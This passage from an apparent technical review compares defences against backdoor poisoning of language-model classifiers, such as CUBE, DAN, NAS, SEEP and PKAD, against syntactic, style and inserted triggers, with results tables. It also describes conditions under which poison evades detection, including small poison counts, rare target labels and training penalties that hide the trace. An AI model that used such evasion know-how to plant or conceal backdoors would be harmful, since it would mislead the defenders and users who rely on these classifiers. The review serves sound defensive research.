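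The assumption that poison is in the minority has to hold within the target label, not only in the dataset as a whole. AG's News has 108,000 training texts in four roughly equal classes. If the attacker poisons 20% of them at random, 21,600 poisoned texts carry the target label, along with about the same number of clean texts, so CUBE might keep the wrong cluster. At the 10% rate that Cui and colleagues used, the clean texts with that label outnumber the poisoned ones by more than two to one. A defender whose dataset has many classes should therefore inspect the discarded clusters before trusting the largest one.

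### CUBE against ONION

Cui and colleagues poisoned 10% of each dataset with mixed labels, applied each filter, and trained BERT on the result. In the table below, the baseline is the ASR with all poison removed, as a perfect filter would leave it. The last column shows the share of the ASR above this baseline that CUBE eliminated. For the syntactic trigger on SST-2, this is (86.08 − 45.61) / (86.08 − 32.46), or about 75%.

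| Dataset and trigger | No defence | ONION | CUBE | All poison removed | Share eliminated by CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, syntactic | 86.08% | 89.25% | 45.61% | 32.46% | 75% |
| SST-2, style | 77.30% | 83.37% | 22.43% | 29.02% | 114% |
| HSOL, syntactic | 98.23% | 97.10% | 10.47% | 7.72% | 97% |
| HSOL, style | 70.39% | 66.86% | 5.92% | 3.78% | 97% |
| AG's News, syntactic | 98.05% | 93.37% | 5.72% | 4.96% | 99% |
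| AG's News, style | 82.22% | 80.12% | 4.71% | 5.01% | 100% |

In this test, clustering clearly catches what perplexity filters miss. ONION, the perplexity filter, never lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 5 points, and on SST-2 the ASR is higher with ONION than without it. CUBE, the clustering method, comes within 3 points of a perfect filter or does better than one, except against the syntactic trigger on SST-2.

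For the style trigger on SST-2, the share exceeds 100% because the ASR after CUBE is 6.6 points below the ASR with all poison removed. That gap probably comes from variation between training runs and from the clean reviews that CUBE also discarded, so differences of a few points in this table deserve little weight.

The shortfall for the syntactic trigger on SST-2 is larger, at 13 points, and it appears again in a second set of runs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran CUBE on the same datasets in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*. CUBE lowered the syntactic ASR on SST-2 from 89.8% to 48.9%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 29.9%, so CUBE achieved about 68% of the possible reduction. Their other five results for these triggers are close to the original ones. Because they used Cui and colleagues' software with its default settings, the agreement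 shows that the results are repeatable, but not that they would hold with a different set-up.

Cui and colleagues were protecting BERT, but they clustered representations from RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. They say they chose it to help with syntactic and style triggers. A defender can do the same, since the model that inspects the data doesn't have to be the one that is deployed. But the table therefore shows only that these triggers form clusters in RoBERTa. The evidence that they do so in BERT is mainly a set of plots.

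CUBE's failure on the inserted word in HSOL is more surprising. It left the ASR at 100%, and Wang and colleagues got the same result. Yet CUBE lowered the ASR of an inserted sentence on the same dataset to 5%. CUBE missed the kind of trigger that ONION was built to find, though ONION itself only lowered the ASR to 43%. Neither study explains why CUBE failed. The model may have placed the poisoned posts on top of the clean posts with the target label, as at (2, 0) in the two-coordinate example, or the poisoned posts may have formed a cluster that CUBE kept by mistake.

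On AG's News, CUBE also lowered clean accuracy by about three points with the syntactic and style triggers. For the syntactic trigger, accuracy was 90.6% without a defence, 87.6% after CUBE and 91.2% with only the poison removed. CUBE must therefore have discarded useful clean articles. This isn't surprising, because a single news topic may contain several natural groups. If football and tennis form separate clusters within "sports", CUBE keeps only the larger one.

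### Why a low ASR doesn't mean the poison is gone

These experiments measure how the retrained model behaves, not how many poisoned examples the filter found, and the two can differ widely. In You, Hammoudeh and Lowd's test on SST-2, clean-label poison at a 1% rate still worked when GPT-3.5 wrote the biblical rewrites, but had no clear effect when STRAP wrote them. A filter that left that much poison in the data would look useless against GPT-3.5's rewrites and nearly perfect against STRAP's.

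CUBE's good results on the style trigger come from a STRAP attack, and a fair amount of that poison could have survived without raising the ASR. For the syntactic trigger on SST-2, by contrast, the ASR of 46% might come from a modest number of surviving examples. The experimenters know which examples they altered, so they could settle this just by counting the poisoned examples in the discarded clusters.

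The problem carries over to methods built on CUBE. Chapagain and colleagues base their repair on the trigger they infer from CUBE's output. They didn't measure the precision or recall of this step, and they note that errors in it could weaken the repair. Poor detection may therefore partly explain the disappointing result for Mistral on news classification.

### Later tests of CUBE

You and Lowd tested how well CUBE protected a RoBERTa model against half as much poison, 5% of SST-2. The attacks were nominally clean-label, but human readers judged that most of the syntactic rewrites no longer matched their labels.

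| Trigger | ASR without defence | ASR after CUBE |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| Syntactic | 80.6% | 22.0% |
| Biblical style | 99.6% | 6.0% |
| Tweet style | 95.9% | 0.0% |
| Old-fashioned word choice | 99.7% | 43.5% |
| Informal language and slang | 97.3% | 38.9% |
| Short, choppy sentences | 99.8% | 32.0% |

CUBE did better on the syntactic trigger here than in the original test, and it almost eliminated the ASR of the two strongly marked styles. It was weaker on triggers that consist of a single stylistic feature, though it still removed more than half of their ASR. It is unclear how much of the remaining ASR is due to surviving poison, because the test doesn't include a model trained with all the poison removed.

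The inserted sentence got through almost unaffected, although CUBE handled it well on all three of Cui and colleagues' datasets. Together with the result for the inserted word on HSOL, this suggests that how obvious a trigger is to a person does little to predict whether it will form a cluster. A rewrite in biblical English changes most of a sentence, while a model may need only a small internal change to react to a fixed phrase.

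Liu and colleagues measured detection directly and got CUBE's worst result so far. They poisoned 55 questions in TREC, a dataset of short questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. CUBE caught none of them with either a syntactic trigger or an emotional style. With the syntactic trigger, it also discarded 15% of the clean questions.

The paper's AUROCs for these two triggers, 42.48% and 49.99%, add no separate evidence. CUBE gives only a yes or a no for each example, so its AUROC is the average of the share of poison it removes and the share of clean text it keeps. For the syntactic trigger, that is (0 + 84.96) / 2, or 42.48%.

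Liu and colleagues conclude that emotional rewrites overlap too much with clean text for clustering to separate them. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that emotional text forms a distinct cluster in a model's representations. The test's design may explain the result instead. HDBSCAN ignores groups below a minimum size set by the user, and the 55 poisoned examples may be too few. The target label was also "abbreviation", by far the rarest class in TREC, with 86 of the 5,452 questions in the standard training set. The poison was about 1% of the dataset but a large share of that label, so CUBE, which keeps the largest cluster in each label, could easily have kept a poisoned one.

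CUBE also missed both fixed phrases in the same test, and it caught only 16% of the examples poisoned with a pair of inserted words. Because it failed on every kind of trigger, the result is stronger evidence about the test conditions than about syntax or style.

The amount of poison may be an important part of those conditions:

| Test | Poisoned examples | Syntactic trigger after CUBE | Style trigger after CUBE |
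|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, AG's News | 10,800 | ASR 98% → 6% | ASR 82% → 5% |
| Cui and colleagues, SST-2 | 692 | ASR 86% → 46% | ASR 77% → 22% |
| Cui and colleagues, HSOL | 582 | ASR 98% → 10% | ASR 70% → 6% |
| You and Lowd, SST-2 | 346 | ASR 81% → 22% | ASR 100% → 6% |
| Liu and colleagues, TREC | 55 | none found | none found |

CUBE's performance doesn't decline steadily as the number of poisoned examples falls, and the tests also differ in dataset and label type. Still, all of CUBE's successes come from tests with hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples, and an attacker may need far fewer. On TREC, 55 syntactic examples were enough for an ASR of at least 97% on the four models that Liu and colleagues tested. Researchers should repeat the SST-2 experiment at several poisoning rates and count the examples that CUBE removes.

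### Testing what the trigger does

Other detectors look for a trigger's effect on the model's answers instead of a cluster or an odd word. A trigger has to recur in the training data for a model to learn it, so BMC, a method from Wang and colleagues, counts how many examples share each word, phrase, sentence structure and style. It treats anything found in more than 0.5% of the dataset as a candidate trigger, then adds each candidate to examples that lack it. If at least about 85% of those examples end up with the same label, BMC removes every training example that contains the candidate.

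BMC's clearest advantage over CUBE is on the syntactic trigger in SST-2, where it lowered the ASR to 35.7%, compared with 48.9% for CUBE. BMC eliminated about 90% of the removable ASR in that test. On the inserted word in HSOL, which CUBE missed, BMC lowered the ASR from 100% to 19%. On the other syntactic and style tests, the two methods differ by at most 4 points.

The test favors BMC because BMC uses the same tools that the attacks used to make the poison. It adds sentence structures with SCPN and styles with the style-transfer system behind STRAP. Its search for styles also depends on a classifier that distinguishes a fixed set of them, so a style outside that set, or a paraphrase trigger with no named style, might never become a candidate.

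Another approach is to disrupt the trigger in every input without first detecting it. Qi and colleagues used SCPN to rewrite each test sentence to a common structure before BERT classified it. On SST-2, the syntactic ASR fell from 98% to 62%, but clean accuracy fell from 91% to 79%. Translating each sentence into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by almost as much and lowered the ASR only to 92%. Neither method is a practical defence, though the first result confirms that the model was responding largely to sentence structure.

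Li and colleagues do the reverse, keeping each input's structure and replacing its meaning. Their method leaves punctuation, rare words and grammatical words such as "when" and "if" in place, and swaps the other words for ones that the classifier associates with a different label. The classifier should then label a clean positive review filled with negative words as negative. If the label stays the same with high confidence in more than 8 of 10 attempts, the method flags the input, because something other than its meaning seems to determine the label.

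On BERT, this method gave F1 scores of 91 to 99 over five syntactic templates and three datasets, while ONION's recall on the same inputs was between 2% and 25%. The method needs the model's predictions and a sample of clean text, but not the model's representations. It also assumes that the trigger isn't in the words that carry the meaning. That assumption fits a trigger like an opening subordinate clause, but a style trigger can lie partly in ordinary word choice, and Li and colleagues didn't test one.

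The F1 scores come from tests in which half the inputs were poisoned. On SST-2, the reported precision and recall imply that the method wrongly flagged 7 to 14 of every 100 clean reviews, depending on the template. At the earlier rate of 100 triggered inputs per 100,000, it would raise 7,000 to 14,000 false alarms.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes two newer detectors that also work from the model's answers alone. BBCaL checks whether a prediction stays consistent as the input changes step by step, and Chain-of-Scrutiny asks the model for its reasoning and checks whether it supports the answer. The paper compares defences at a fixed false-alarm rate on clean data, which is a better guide than F1 to how they would perform when triggers are rare.

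## Do distance and training-dynamics scores find traces that clustering misses?

Clustering needs a group to find, so it can miss small amounts of poison and is little use for screening single inputs. Two kinds of score avoid this problem. A distance score measures how far an input lies from known clean text, and a training-dynamics score tracks how confident a model becomes in each example as it trains. Both find poison that clustering misses, including nearly all the syntactic poison in some tests. But syntactic and style triggers are still harder to detect than inserted words. On BERT, the best distance score covered below missed about a third of the inputs in biblical style and 44% of those with the syntactic trigger.

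### Measuring distance from clean text

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* introduces DAN, a detector that screens inputs to a trained model. The defender needs the model and a small set of clean texts. DAN uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much clean text normally varies in each direction.

Suppose clean reviews vary along two independent coordinates, with a standard deviation of 10 on the first and 0.5 on the second. A trigger that shifts a review by 4 along the second coordinate leaves it closer to the average than many clean reviews are. But 4 is eight standard deviations on that coordinate, so the review is highly unusual. The Mahalanobis distance captures this:

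M(x) = (h − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − c)

Here h is the representation of x, c is the average clean representation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A review that is 4 away from the average along the second coordinate has M = (4 / 0.5)² = 64, while the average M for clean reviews is 2.

DAN applies this at every layer:

1. Run the clean texts through the model. At each layer, compute the average representation for each label and one covariance matrix shared by all labels.
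2. For a new input, compute M at each layer, using whichever label's average is nearest.
3. Subtract the mean M of some held-out clean texts at that layer and divide by their standard deviation. Otherwise, layers with large distances would dominate.
4. Take the largest of these normalised distances as the input's score.

Mahalanobis distance improves on ordinary distance only if the trigger moves text in a direction where clean text varies little. In the earlier 768-dimensional example, clean text varied equally in every direction, so both distances would rank inputs identically, with an AUROC of about 61%.

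A detector needs to check every layer because a trace can fade before the last one, as in the two-coordinate example. With an inserted sentence as the trigger, detection AUROC for BERT on SST-2 was at or below about 52% in the first five layers, above 99% in layers 7 to 10, and 75% in the last. For one inserted-word attack, it fell from 99% in layer 6 to 52% in layer 12. Across four attacks, a detector that used only layer 12 missed 70% of poisoned inputs on average, while DAN missed 0.8%. Cui and colleagues built CUBE around last-layer representations, which may also be why it missed some fixed phrases.

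DAN detected each of the six attacks in the main experiments with an AUROC above 99% at the best layer for that attack. But all six attacks insert words or sentences, so these results don't show whether DAN can detect a syntactic or style trigger. On DeBERTa, another transformer model, DAN missed 45% of inputs with an inserted sentence, so it isn't always reliable even for insertions.

### DAN on syntactic and style triggers

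The evidence on these triggers comes from later papers that use DAN as a baseline. *PKAD* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested DAN on Gemma-7B, a general language model, using six datasets. DAN's F1 scores were 97 to 100 for inserted words and sentences, 79 to 100 for the syntactic trigger, and 36 to 100 for the style trigger. So DAN sometimes detects a syntactic or style trigger almost perfectly, but not reliably.

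In *SEEP*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) used DAN to clean BERT's training data and found a similar spread. With the syntactic trigger, DAN missed 96% of the poison on SST-2, 12% on QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question), and less than 1% on both AG's News and OLID (a collection of offensive tweets).

### Counting neurons and choosing layers

In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute DAN's weaknesses to the difficulty of measuring distance in high-dimensional spaces. Their own score, NAS, is the share of neurons whose activation on an input is within three standard deviations of that neuron's mean, with both statistics computed on clean text. A low share is suspicious. BERT has 12 × 768 = 9,216 of these activations. If they followed a normal distribution, about 25 would fall outside the range for a typical clean text, so an input with several hundred outside it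 would stand out.

In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues return to the Mahalanobis distance but use only the three layers that best separate the clean classes. Their detector, MS, adds a second score for how the representation changes between layers. It puts the layer-to-layer differences in a matrix and computes the largest singular value as a share of the total. A high share means that most of the change runs in a single direction, which might be the trigger's effect. Across three models, this second score raised the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.05 points for style triggers and 0.04 to 1.1 points for syntactic triggers.

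Both papers tested BERT on SST-2 with 20% of the training data poisoned. These are the AUROCs:

| Trigger | DAN, Yi and colleagues | DAN, Hu and colleagues | NAS, Yi and colleagues | NAS, Hu and colleagues | MS, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 70.4% | 91.0% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Inserted sentence | 64.6% | 58.0% | 98.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Style, biblical | 72.9% | 79.8% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
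| Syntactic | 79.1% | 77.2% | 88.8% | 72.8% | 90.3% |

NAS and MS are nearly perfect on insertions and clearly worse on the other two triggers. The ranking of the detectors is less certain. The two papers used the same triggers, learning rate and number of training epochs, yet their results for NAS on the syntactic trigger differ by 16 points. DAN's results for insertions are also much worse here than in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* or in Chen and colleagues' test, which makes comparisons with it hard to trust. Each paper also reports the best average for its own method. I am therefore wary of any claim that rests on a difference of about 10 points between detectors.

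SST-2 also seems unusually hard. On Yelp reviews, HSOL and AG's News, Yi and colleagues report AUROCs for these two triggers of 85% to 99% with NAS and 88% to nearly 100% with DAN. Short texts can't fully explain the difference, because HSOL's posts are shorter than SST-2's reviews.

AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is. Hu and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of clean text, and on the test data the detectors flagged between 3% and 9% of it. The table gives the share of triggered SST-2 inputs that each detector missed. BART is a transformer of similar age to BERT, and LLaMA 3B and Qwen 3B are small general language models used here as classifiers.

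| Model | Style: DAN | Style: NAS | Style: MS | Syntactic: DAN | Syntactic: NAS | Syntactic: MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64% | 60% | 32% | 82% | 92% | 44% |
| BART | 44% | 0% | 1% | 70% | 86% | 10% |
| LLaMA 3B | 66% | 9% | 0% | 90% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen 3B | 61% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 86% | 13% |

On Qwen 3B, NAS has an AUROC of 91% for the syntactic trigger but misses 86% of the triggered inputs. This is because most triggered inputs look more unusual than a typical clean text, but less unusual than the top 5% of clean texts. To keep false alarms low, a defender has to set the threshold within that top 5%.

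MS does much better at the same threshold, and it detects biblical style almost perfectly on every model except BERT. But at the earlier rate of 100 triggered inputs per 100,000, MS on BERT would still raise about 6,400 false alarms, along with about 68 correct ones for biblical style.

The trace is stronger in the deeper layers. When Hu and colleagues restricted MS to the first half of BERT's layers, its AUROC for the syntactic trigger was 53%, barely above chance, compared with 84% for the second half. For the style trigger, the AUROC was 76% with the first half and 85% with the second. This pattern is consistent with a trace left by training on poisoned data, but showing that would require the same measurements on an unpoisoned BERT.

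### Do the unusual activations matter?

Like a probe, a distance score can pick up a difference that has nothing to do with the model's answer. Yi and colleagues' repair method gives some evidence on this point. It finds a narrow range for each neuron that leaves the model's predictions on clean text roughly unchanged, then clips any activation outside that range.

The HSOL results are the most informative. Clipping every input lowered the ASR from 99% to 46% for the syntactic trigger and from 86% to 36% for the style trigger. An unpoisoned model misclassified 40% and 34% of the same rewritten posts, so clipping removed roughly nine-tenths of the backdoor's effect, with no loss of clean accuracy. The out-of-range activations therefore seem to cause most of the backdoor's effect.

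On SST-2, clipping was less selective. It reduced the ASR from 95% to 43% for syntactic triggers and from 90% to 54% for style triggers, compared with ASRs of 18% and 20% on an unpoisoned model. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points. Much of the backdoor there probably works through activations within the normal range, which would also help explain why NAS does worse on SST-2.

### Using confidence to find the first poisoned examples

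A defender with a suspect dataset can also watch the model learn. Backdoored models tend to become extremely confident about poisoned examples, because the trigger predicts the label so reliably. He and colleagues' method, SEEP, uses this to find a few poisoned examples and then looks for others nearby:

1. Train a model on the suspect data. After each epoch, record p, the probability that the model gives to each example's label.
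2. Average 1/(1 − p) over the epochs. This exaggerates differences near certainty: a p of 0.99 gives 100, and a p of 0.999 gives 1,000.
3. Take the 1% of examples with the highest averages as seeds.
4. Add each seed's five nearest neighbours in the model's last layer, then the neighbours of those, and so on.
5. Stop when the newly added examples lie in regions where the seeds are sparse.

The seeds help SEEP identify which group of samples is poisoned, which CUBE has to assume. He and colleagues' plot of SST-2 with inserted-word poison shows two outlying groups, and it's impossible to tell from their positions alone which is poisoned. SEEP uses the model's confidence to choose between them.

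He and colleagues poisoned 20% of four datasets. This table shows the share of poisoned data that each method missed, averaged over the datasets. The clustering method predates CUBE, and the word substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms.

| Trigger | Clustering | DAN | SEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 70.9% | 6.1% | 0.05% |
| Inserted sentence | 70.8% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| Syntactic | 46.0% | 27.1% | 0.6% |
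| Word substitution | 76.3% | 24.4% | 4.2% |

Clustering and DAN each discarded as many examples as SEEP, so SEEP's better results didn't come from discarding more. For the syntactic trigger, SEEP missed between 0.1% and 1.6% of the poisoned examples, depending on the dataset. This is strong evidence that syntactically poisoned examples lie close together in BERT's last layer, even where clustering fails to isolate them.

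The poison that a filter misses can be enough to implant the backdoor. On QNLI, DAN missed 12% of the syntactic poison, or about 2,400 examples, and a model trained on the filtered data still had an ASR of 91%. SEEP missed about 320 examples, and the ASR was 13%, compared with 4% for an unpoisoned model.

Syntactic triggers seem to leave a fainter trace than insertions. On SST-2, SEEP discarded 5.8% of the clean examples along with the syntactic poison, but less than 0.3% with either kind of insertion. He and colleagues attribute this to syntactic poison being mixed in with clean text.

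SEEP didn't test a style trigger, and it tested lower poisoning rates only with word substitution. With 1% of SST-2 poisoned that way, SEEP lowered the ASR from 84% to 26%, close to an unpoisoned model's 22%. We don't know whether poisoning 1% of the data with a syntactic trigger would produce such useful seeds.

### Searching before any training

Chen and colleagues' two-stage method, PKAD, uses a general language model that has never seen the suspect dataset, so it doesn't need a poisoned model.

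PKAD first finds the layer where the averages of the dataset's classes are furthest apart in Mahalanobis distance. It then looks for examples that lie much closer to another class than to their labelled class. A hostile review labelled "positive" should be among them. PKAD treats the worst mismatches as suspected poison and the examples that match their labels as presumed clean text. It then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, applies it to the whole dataset, adds whatever the classifier flags to the suspected poison, and repeats until nothing changes.

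With 2% of each dataset poisoned, Gemma-7B gave these results:

| Dataset | Syntactic poison found | Clean text flagged | Style poison found | Clean text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 99.8% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 1.3% |
| SST-2 | 87.8% | 0.7% | 91.2% | 0.04% |
| Financial news | 92.6% | 1.5% | 89.5% | 1.0% |
| MTOP, requests to a digital assistant | 96.4% | 3.5% | 78.8% | 3.7% |
| TREC | 100% | 0.3% | 96.6% | 0.6% |
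| BeaverTails, safe and unsafe chatbot answers | 93.3% | 1.3% | 66.2% | 1.3% |

These rates are more useful than the paper's headline F1 scores, which match what the rates would give if half of the data were poisoned. At the actual rate of 2%, about half of the AG's News articles that PKAD flagged in the style test were clean. Losing those articles matters little when cleaning a large dataset, but a reader would expect fewer false positives from an F1 of 82. The ASRs are even less informative because some of the test sets were tiny. The SST-2 ASRs, for example, are all multiples of 1/17, as they would be if the test set had only 17 examples.

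CUBE failed again on TREC, with F1 scores of 5 or less on every trigger, while PKAD found at least 96% of the poison. The target label was apparently "abbreviation" again, and at a 2% poisoning rate the poison would outnumber the clean questions in that class. These results support the earlier suggestion that CUBE failed because it kept the poison by mistake, not because the poison left no trace.

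PKAD's detection rate depends heavily on the language model. For the syntactic trigger on SST-2, it found 88% of the poison with Gemma-7B and 93% with the smaller Gemma-2B, but only 17% with Llama2-7B and 34% with Llama2-13B. Chen and colleagues link these differences to how well each model does the classification task without training.

PKAD shows that rewritten text with a mismatched label is often easy to separate from clean text in an ordinary language model. Like the perplexity scores, it can't be detecting a learned backdoor, because the model has never trained on the poison.

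### When the outputs look normal

Some filters use only the model's predictions. STRIP randomly replaces some of an input's words and measures the entropy of the predictions. A trigger should keep the model confident in one label even when other words change, so low entropy suggests a trigger. In Yi and colleagues' tests, STRIP had an AUROC between 48% and 54% on every trigger and dataset, which is about as good as guessing, even when the triggers were inserted words.

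In *SynGhost*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to backdoors that an attacker plants in a pretrained model before the victim fine-tunes it. The attacker doesn't know the victim's labels in advance, and triggered texts tend to fall near the boundary between labels, where entropy is high. Their maxEntropy filter therefore flags inputs with unusually high entropy. Against one attack that uses inserted triggers, it lowered the ASR from 100% to 10% without affecting clean text.

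The entropy filter failed against Cheng and colleagues' own attack, which uses five syntactic triggers, because triggered and clean inputs had indistinguishable entropies. Yet the triggered sentences form groups in a plot of the pretrained model's representations. These groups are expected, since the attack's training objective explicitly separates the triggers from clean text and from one another. But they show that a trace can be visible in the representations even when it is absent from the entropy of the outputs. Cheng and colleagues tested the attack against a perplexity filter, pruning and maxEntropy, none of which measures distance in the representations, so we don't yet know how well DAN or NAS would do.

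All of these detectors need some triggered text, which someone who has just downloaded a model may not have. Some model scanners try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for words that force a particular label. This is feasible for a fixed phrase, but a style or sentence structure has no single string to recover. CLIBE, a detector published in 2025, looks for a trace in the weights instead. It searches for a small change to the attention weights that makes the model assign a suspected target label to a few reference texts, then checks how well the change generalises to other texts. If it generalises unusually well, the model probably already has a backdoor to that label. CLIBE doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger, but it flags backdoored models rather than individual triggered inputs.

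### Can training hide the trace?

An attacker who controls training could try to remove the separation that these detectors rely on. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* tests this by penalizing the distance between poisoned and clean representations during training. DAN still missed just 1.5% of inputs with an inserted word, 10.2% of those with an inserted sentence, and none in a third attack that alters the model's vector for a single trigger word. The penalty greatly reduced the overall distance, but poisoned inputs remained far from clean text in certain layers, and DAN uses the layer where the distance is largest.

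This is good evidence, though not a guarantee, that the trace of an insertion is hard to suppress at every layer at once. The argument that a model must encode its trigger implies that triggered text differs from the clean text it came from, but not that it lies far from all clean text. Researchers have also suppressed this kind of separation in image models.

Yi and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both repeated the test with syntactic and style triggers, but they report how well their repairs worked rather than how many inputs their detectors caught. In Yi and colleagues' test, the penalty lowered accuracy on triggered SST-2 reviews after clipping from 57% to 44% for syntax, the largest fall for any trigger, and from 46% to 38% for style. The figures without the penalty are identical to those for clipping with the detector switched off, so the test appears not to have involved NAS.

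Hu and colleagues' repair depends on detection, because it trains the model to move away from its original predictions on the inputs that MS flags. With the penalty, the ASR after repair rose only from 5.5% to 8.4% for syntax and from 5.8% to 12.3% for style, so MS must still have flagged some of the poison, though perhaps not much. Even without the penalty, MS missed 44% of syntactic inputs and 32% of style inputs on BERT, yet the repair still worked.

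The low ASRs are also a little suspicious. Yi and colleagues' unpoisoned BERT misclassified 18% to 20% of such rewrites, so a repaired model with an ASR of 5% makes fewer of these errors than a model that never had a backdoor. With only two labels, moving away from "positive" means moving towards "negative", so the repaired model may have learned to give triggered reviews the opposite label. If so, it still recognises the trigger.

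## Is the detector seeing the trigger, the wrong label or the rewriting tool?

Suppose an attacker rewrites a hostile film review in biblical English and labels it "positive". The result differs from an ordinary positive review in three ways, and any of them could make it stand out in a model's representations:

- The model has learned that biblical English predicts "positive", and it processes such text differently as a result.
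- The review is hostile, so it is unlike other reviews labelled "positive", whatever its style.
- A program wrote the text, and the program's habits or mistakes set it apart from human writing, whatever its label.

Only the learned link between trigger and label is a trace of a backdoor. Most tests so far mix the trigger, the wrong label and the rewriting tool, so a high detection rate doesn't show which one the detector is responding to.

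### How much the tools change a text

Cui and colleagues counted how many grammar errors each trigger adds to a text. They also scored how close the triggered text stays to the original in meaning, where 100 is identical. Each cell gives the change in errors, then the similarity:

| Trigger | SST-2 | HSOL | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | +0.74, 93 | +0.73, 97 | +0.22, 99 |
| Inserted sentence | +0.04, 84 | +0.04, 80 | −0.46, 92 |
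| Syntactic | +0.71, 66 | +3.30, 40 | +5.14, 45 |
| Style | −2.61, 59 | −0.34, 66 | −1.07, 66 |

One of their examples shows what a similarity score in this range can mean. The original review is "well-shot but badly written tale set in a future ravaged by dragons". SCPN's syntactic rewrite opens with a clause about a destroyed story of the war, then says "the story of death was in a future ravaged by dragons". It keeps the setting but loses both the praise and the criticism. The biblical version keeps both, as "well set but grievously written".

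On SST-2, SCPN adds about as many errors as inserting a single word does, but on HSOL, where the average post has 14 words, it adds more than three errors. Against the syntactic trigger, CUBE was least effective on SST-2, and Yi and colleagues' distance scores were weaker there than on HSOL or AG's News. We would expect this if the detectors were partly picking up SCPN's errors. But these are only three datasets, and the pattern doesn't hold for the style trigger. The style rewrites are least similar to the originals on SST-2, yet DAN detected them less well there than on the other datasets.

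The error counts are also uncertain. Li and colleagues, who introduced the ChatGPT paraphrase trigger, ran a grammar checker on SCPN's output too and found fewer errors than in the original texts, with 3.00 per text compared with 3.76 on SST-2, and 4.96 compared with 5.89 on AG's News. The difference may come from formatting, since SST-2's reviews lack capital letters and a checker may count that as a mistake. Both studies find that SCPN changes the meaning a lot, so that result is firmer.

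### Damaged meaning and attack success

Part of the attack success rate on SST-2 arises because the syntactic rewrites damage the meaning of the sentences. When Cui and colleagues removed all the poison, the rewrites still flipped 32% of predictions on SST-2, but only 8% on HSOL and 5% on AG's News. Shen and colleagues found a similar contrast in clean BERT models, with 25% on SST-2, 6% on AG's News and 4% on OLID.

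The flips don't track the similarity scores, which are lowest on HSOL and AG's News. One likely reason is that one slur left after rewriting is enough to mark a post as hateful, while changing one adjective can remove a film review's sentiment. AG's News also has four labels, and a misclassified article counts as a successful attack only if it gets the target label.

Shen and colleagues examined why clean models give the target label to so many style rewrites. A perplexity test flagged 21% of the poetry-style rewrites as unlike the training data. In other cases, the rewriting had changed the true label. For example, one rewritten review reads "this is the great work of polanski", so positive is the correct label.

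In Shen and colleagues' most extreme case, a hate-speech dataset, a clean BERT gave the target label to 89–91% of the style rewrites, and training on poisoned data raised this by at most 1.5 points. These baselines may be too high, like their other figures for style. If the baselines are correct, a detector that separated these rewrites from clean text would be detecting almost no backdoor.

Rewriting a text can also change whether its label is wrong. If SCPN removes the hostility from a negative review, labelling it "positive" no longer contradicts the text much. In a clean-label attack, a positive review may lose its praise but keep its label, which then fits the text less well. The syntactic rewrites by You and Lowd had this problem. Experimenters therefore can't rule out label conflict just by leaving the labels unchanged.

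### Detection when the labels are right

A clean-label test on AG's News is still the best available check on whether detectors need wrong labels. The topic of a news item is harder to destroy than the sentiment of a one-line review, so most labels probably stayed correct. You and colleagues measured the ASR with and without CUBE:

| Trigger | Rewriting tool | No defence | After CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
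| Syntactic | SCPN | 99.9% | 66.0% |
| Biblical style | GPT-3.5 | 99.9% | 17.6% |
| Gen-Z style | GPT-3.5 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| Sports style | GPT-3.5 | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| No named style | GPT-3.5 | 96.1% | 45.2% |

CUBE removed most of the effect of the biblical and Gen-Z styles, so clustering doesn't depend on wrong labels, though they may still help. In Cui and colleagues' mixed-label test on the same dataset, where about three quarters of the poisoned examples would have had the wrong label, CUBE cut the syntactic ASR to 6%. The two tests may also have used different amounts of poison, so the labels may not fully explain the gap between their results.

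The table is also evidence against the idea that CUBE detects only the rewriting tool. GPT-3.5 wrote the last four sets of rewrites, so any fingerprint common to all its writing was present in each of them. Yet the ASR after CUBE ranged from 14% to 73%. The style must matter as well as the tool, unless GPT-3.5's fingerprint is much fainter in the sports commentator style.

Detection also doesn't require the model to have learned a link between the trigger and the label. Chen and colleagues' PKAD found most of the syntactic poison in SST-2 using a model that had never trained on the data. Its search begins with mismatched labels, so it may benefit from both the wrong labels and the rewriting.

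### A dense cluster in an unnamed model

The tightest reported cluster for a style trigger is in *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses PCA, which projects points onto the directions of greatest variation, to plot the representations of ordinary texts and of texts rewritten in biblical style. The ordinary texts are spread out, while the rewritten ones form a dense cluster. The average cosine similarity was 0.99 between two rewritten texts (an angle of about 8 degrees), 0.88 between two ordinary texts (about 28 degrees) and 0.89 between two texts with an inserted trigger (about 27 degrees).

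Zhao and colleagues conclude that defenders can easily intercept such inputs. However, they don't name the model behind the plot, and the meaning of the result depends on which model it was. Their own experiments don't resolve this, because they only test attacks that insert words or pieces of words.

In a separate test on BERT, two texts containing an inserted trigger had a similarity of 0.99 if the model was backdoored and 0.65 if it was clean. In the style analysis, inserting a trigger made almost no difference, so that model apparently had no working backdoor for that trigger. It probably either was clean or had only a style backdoor.

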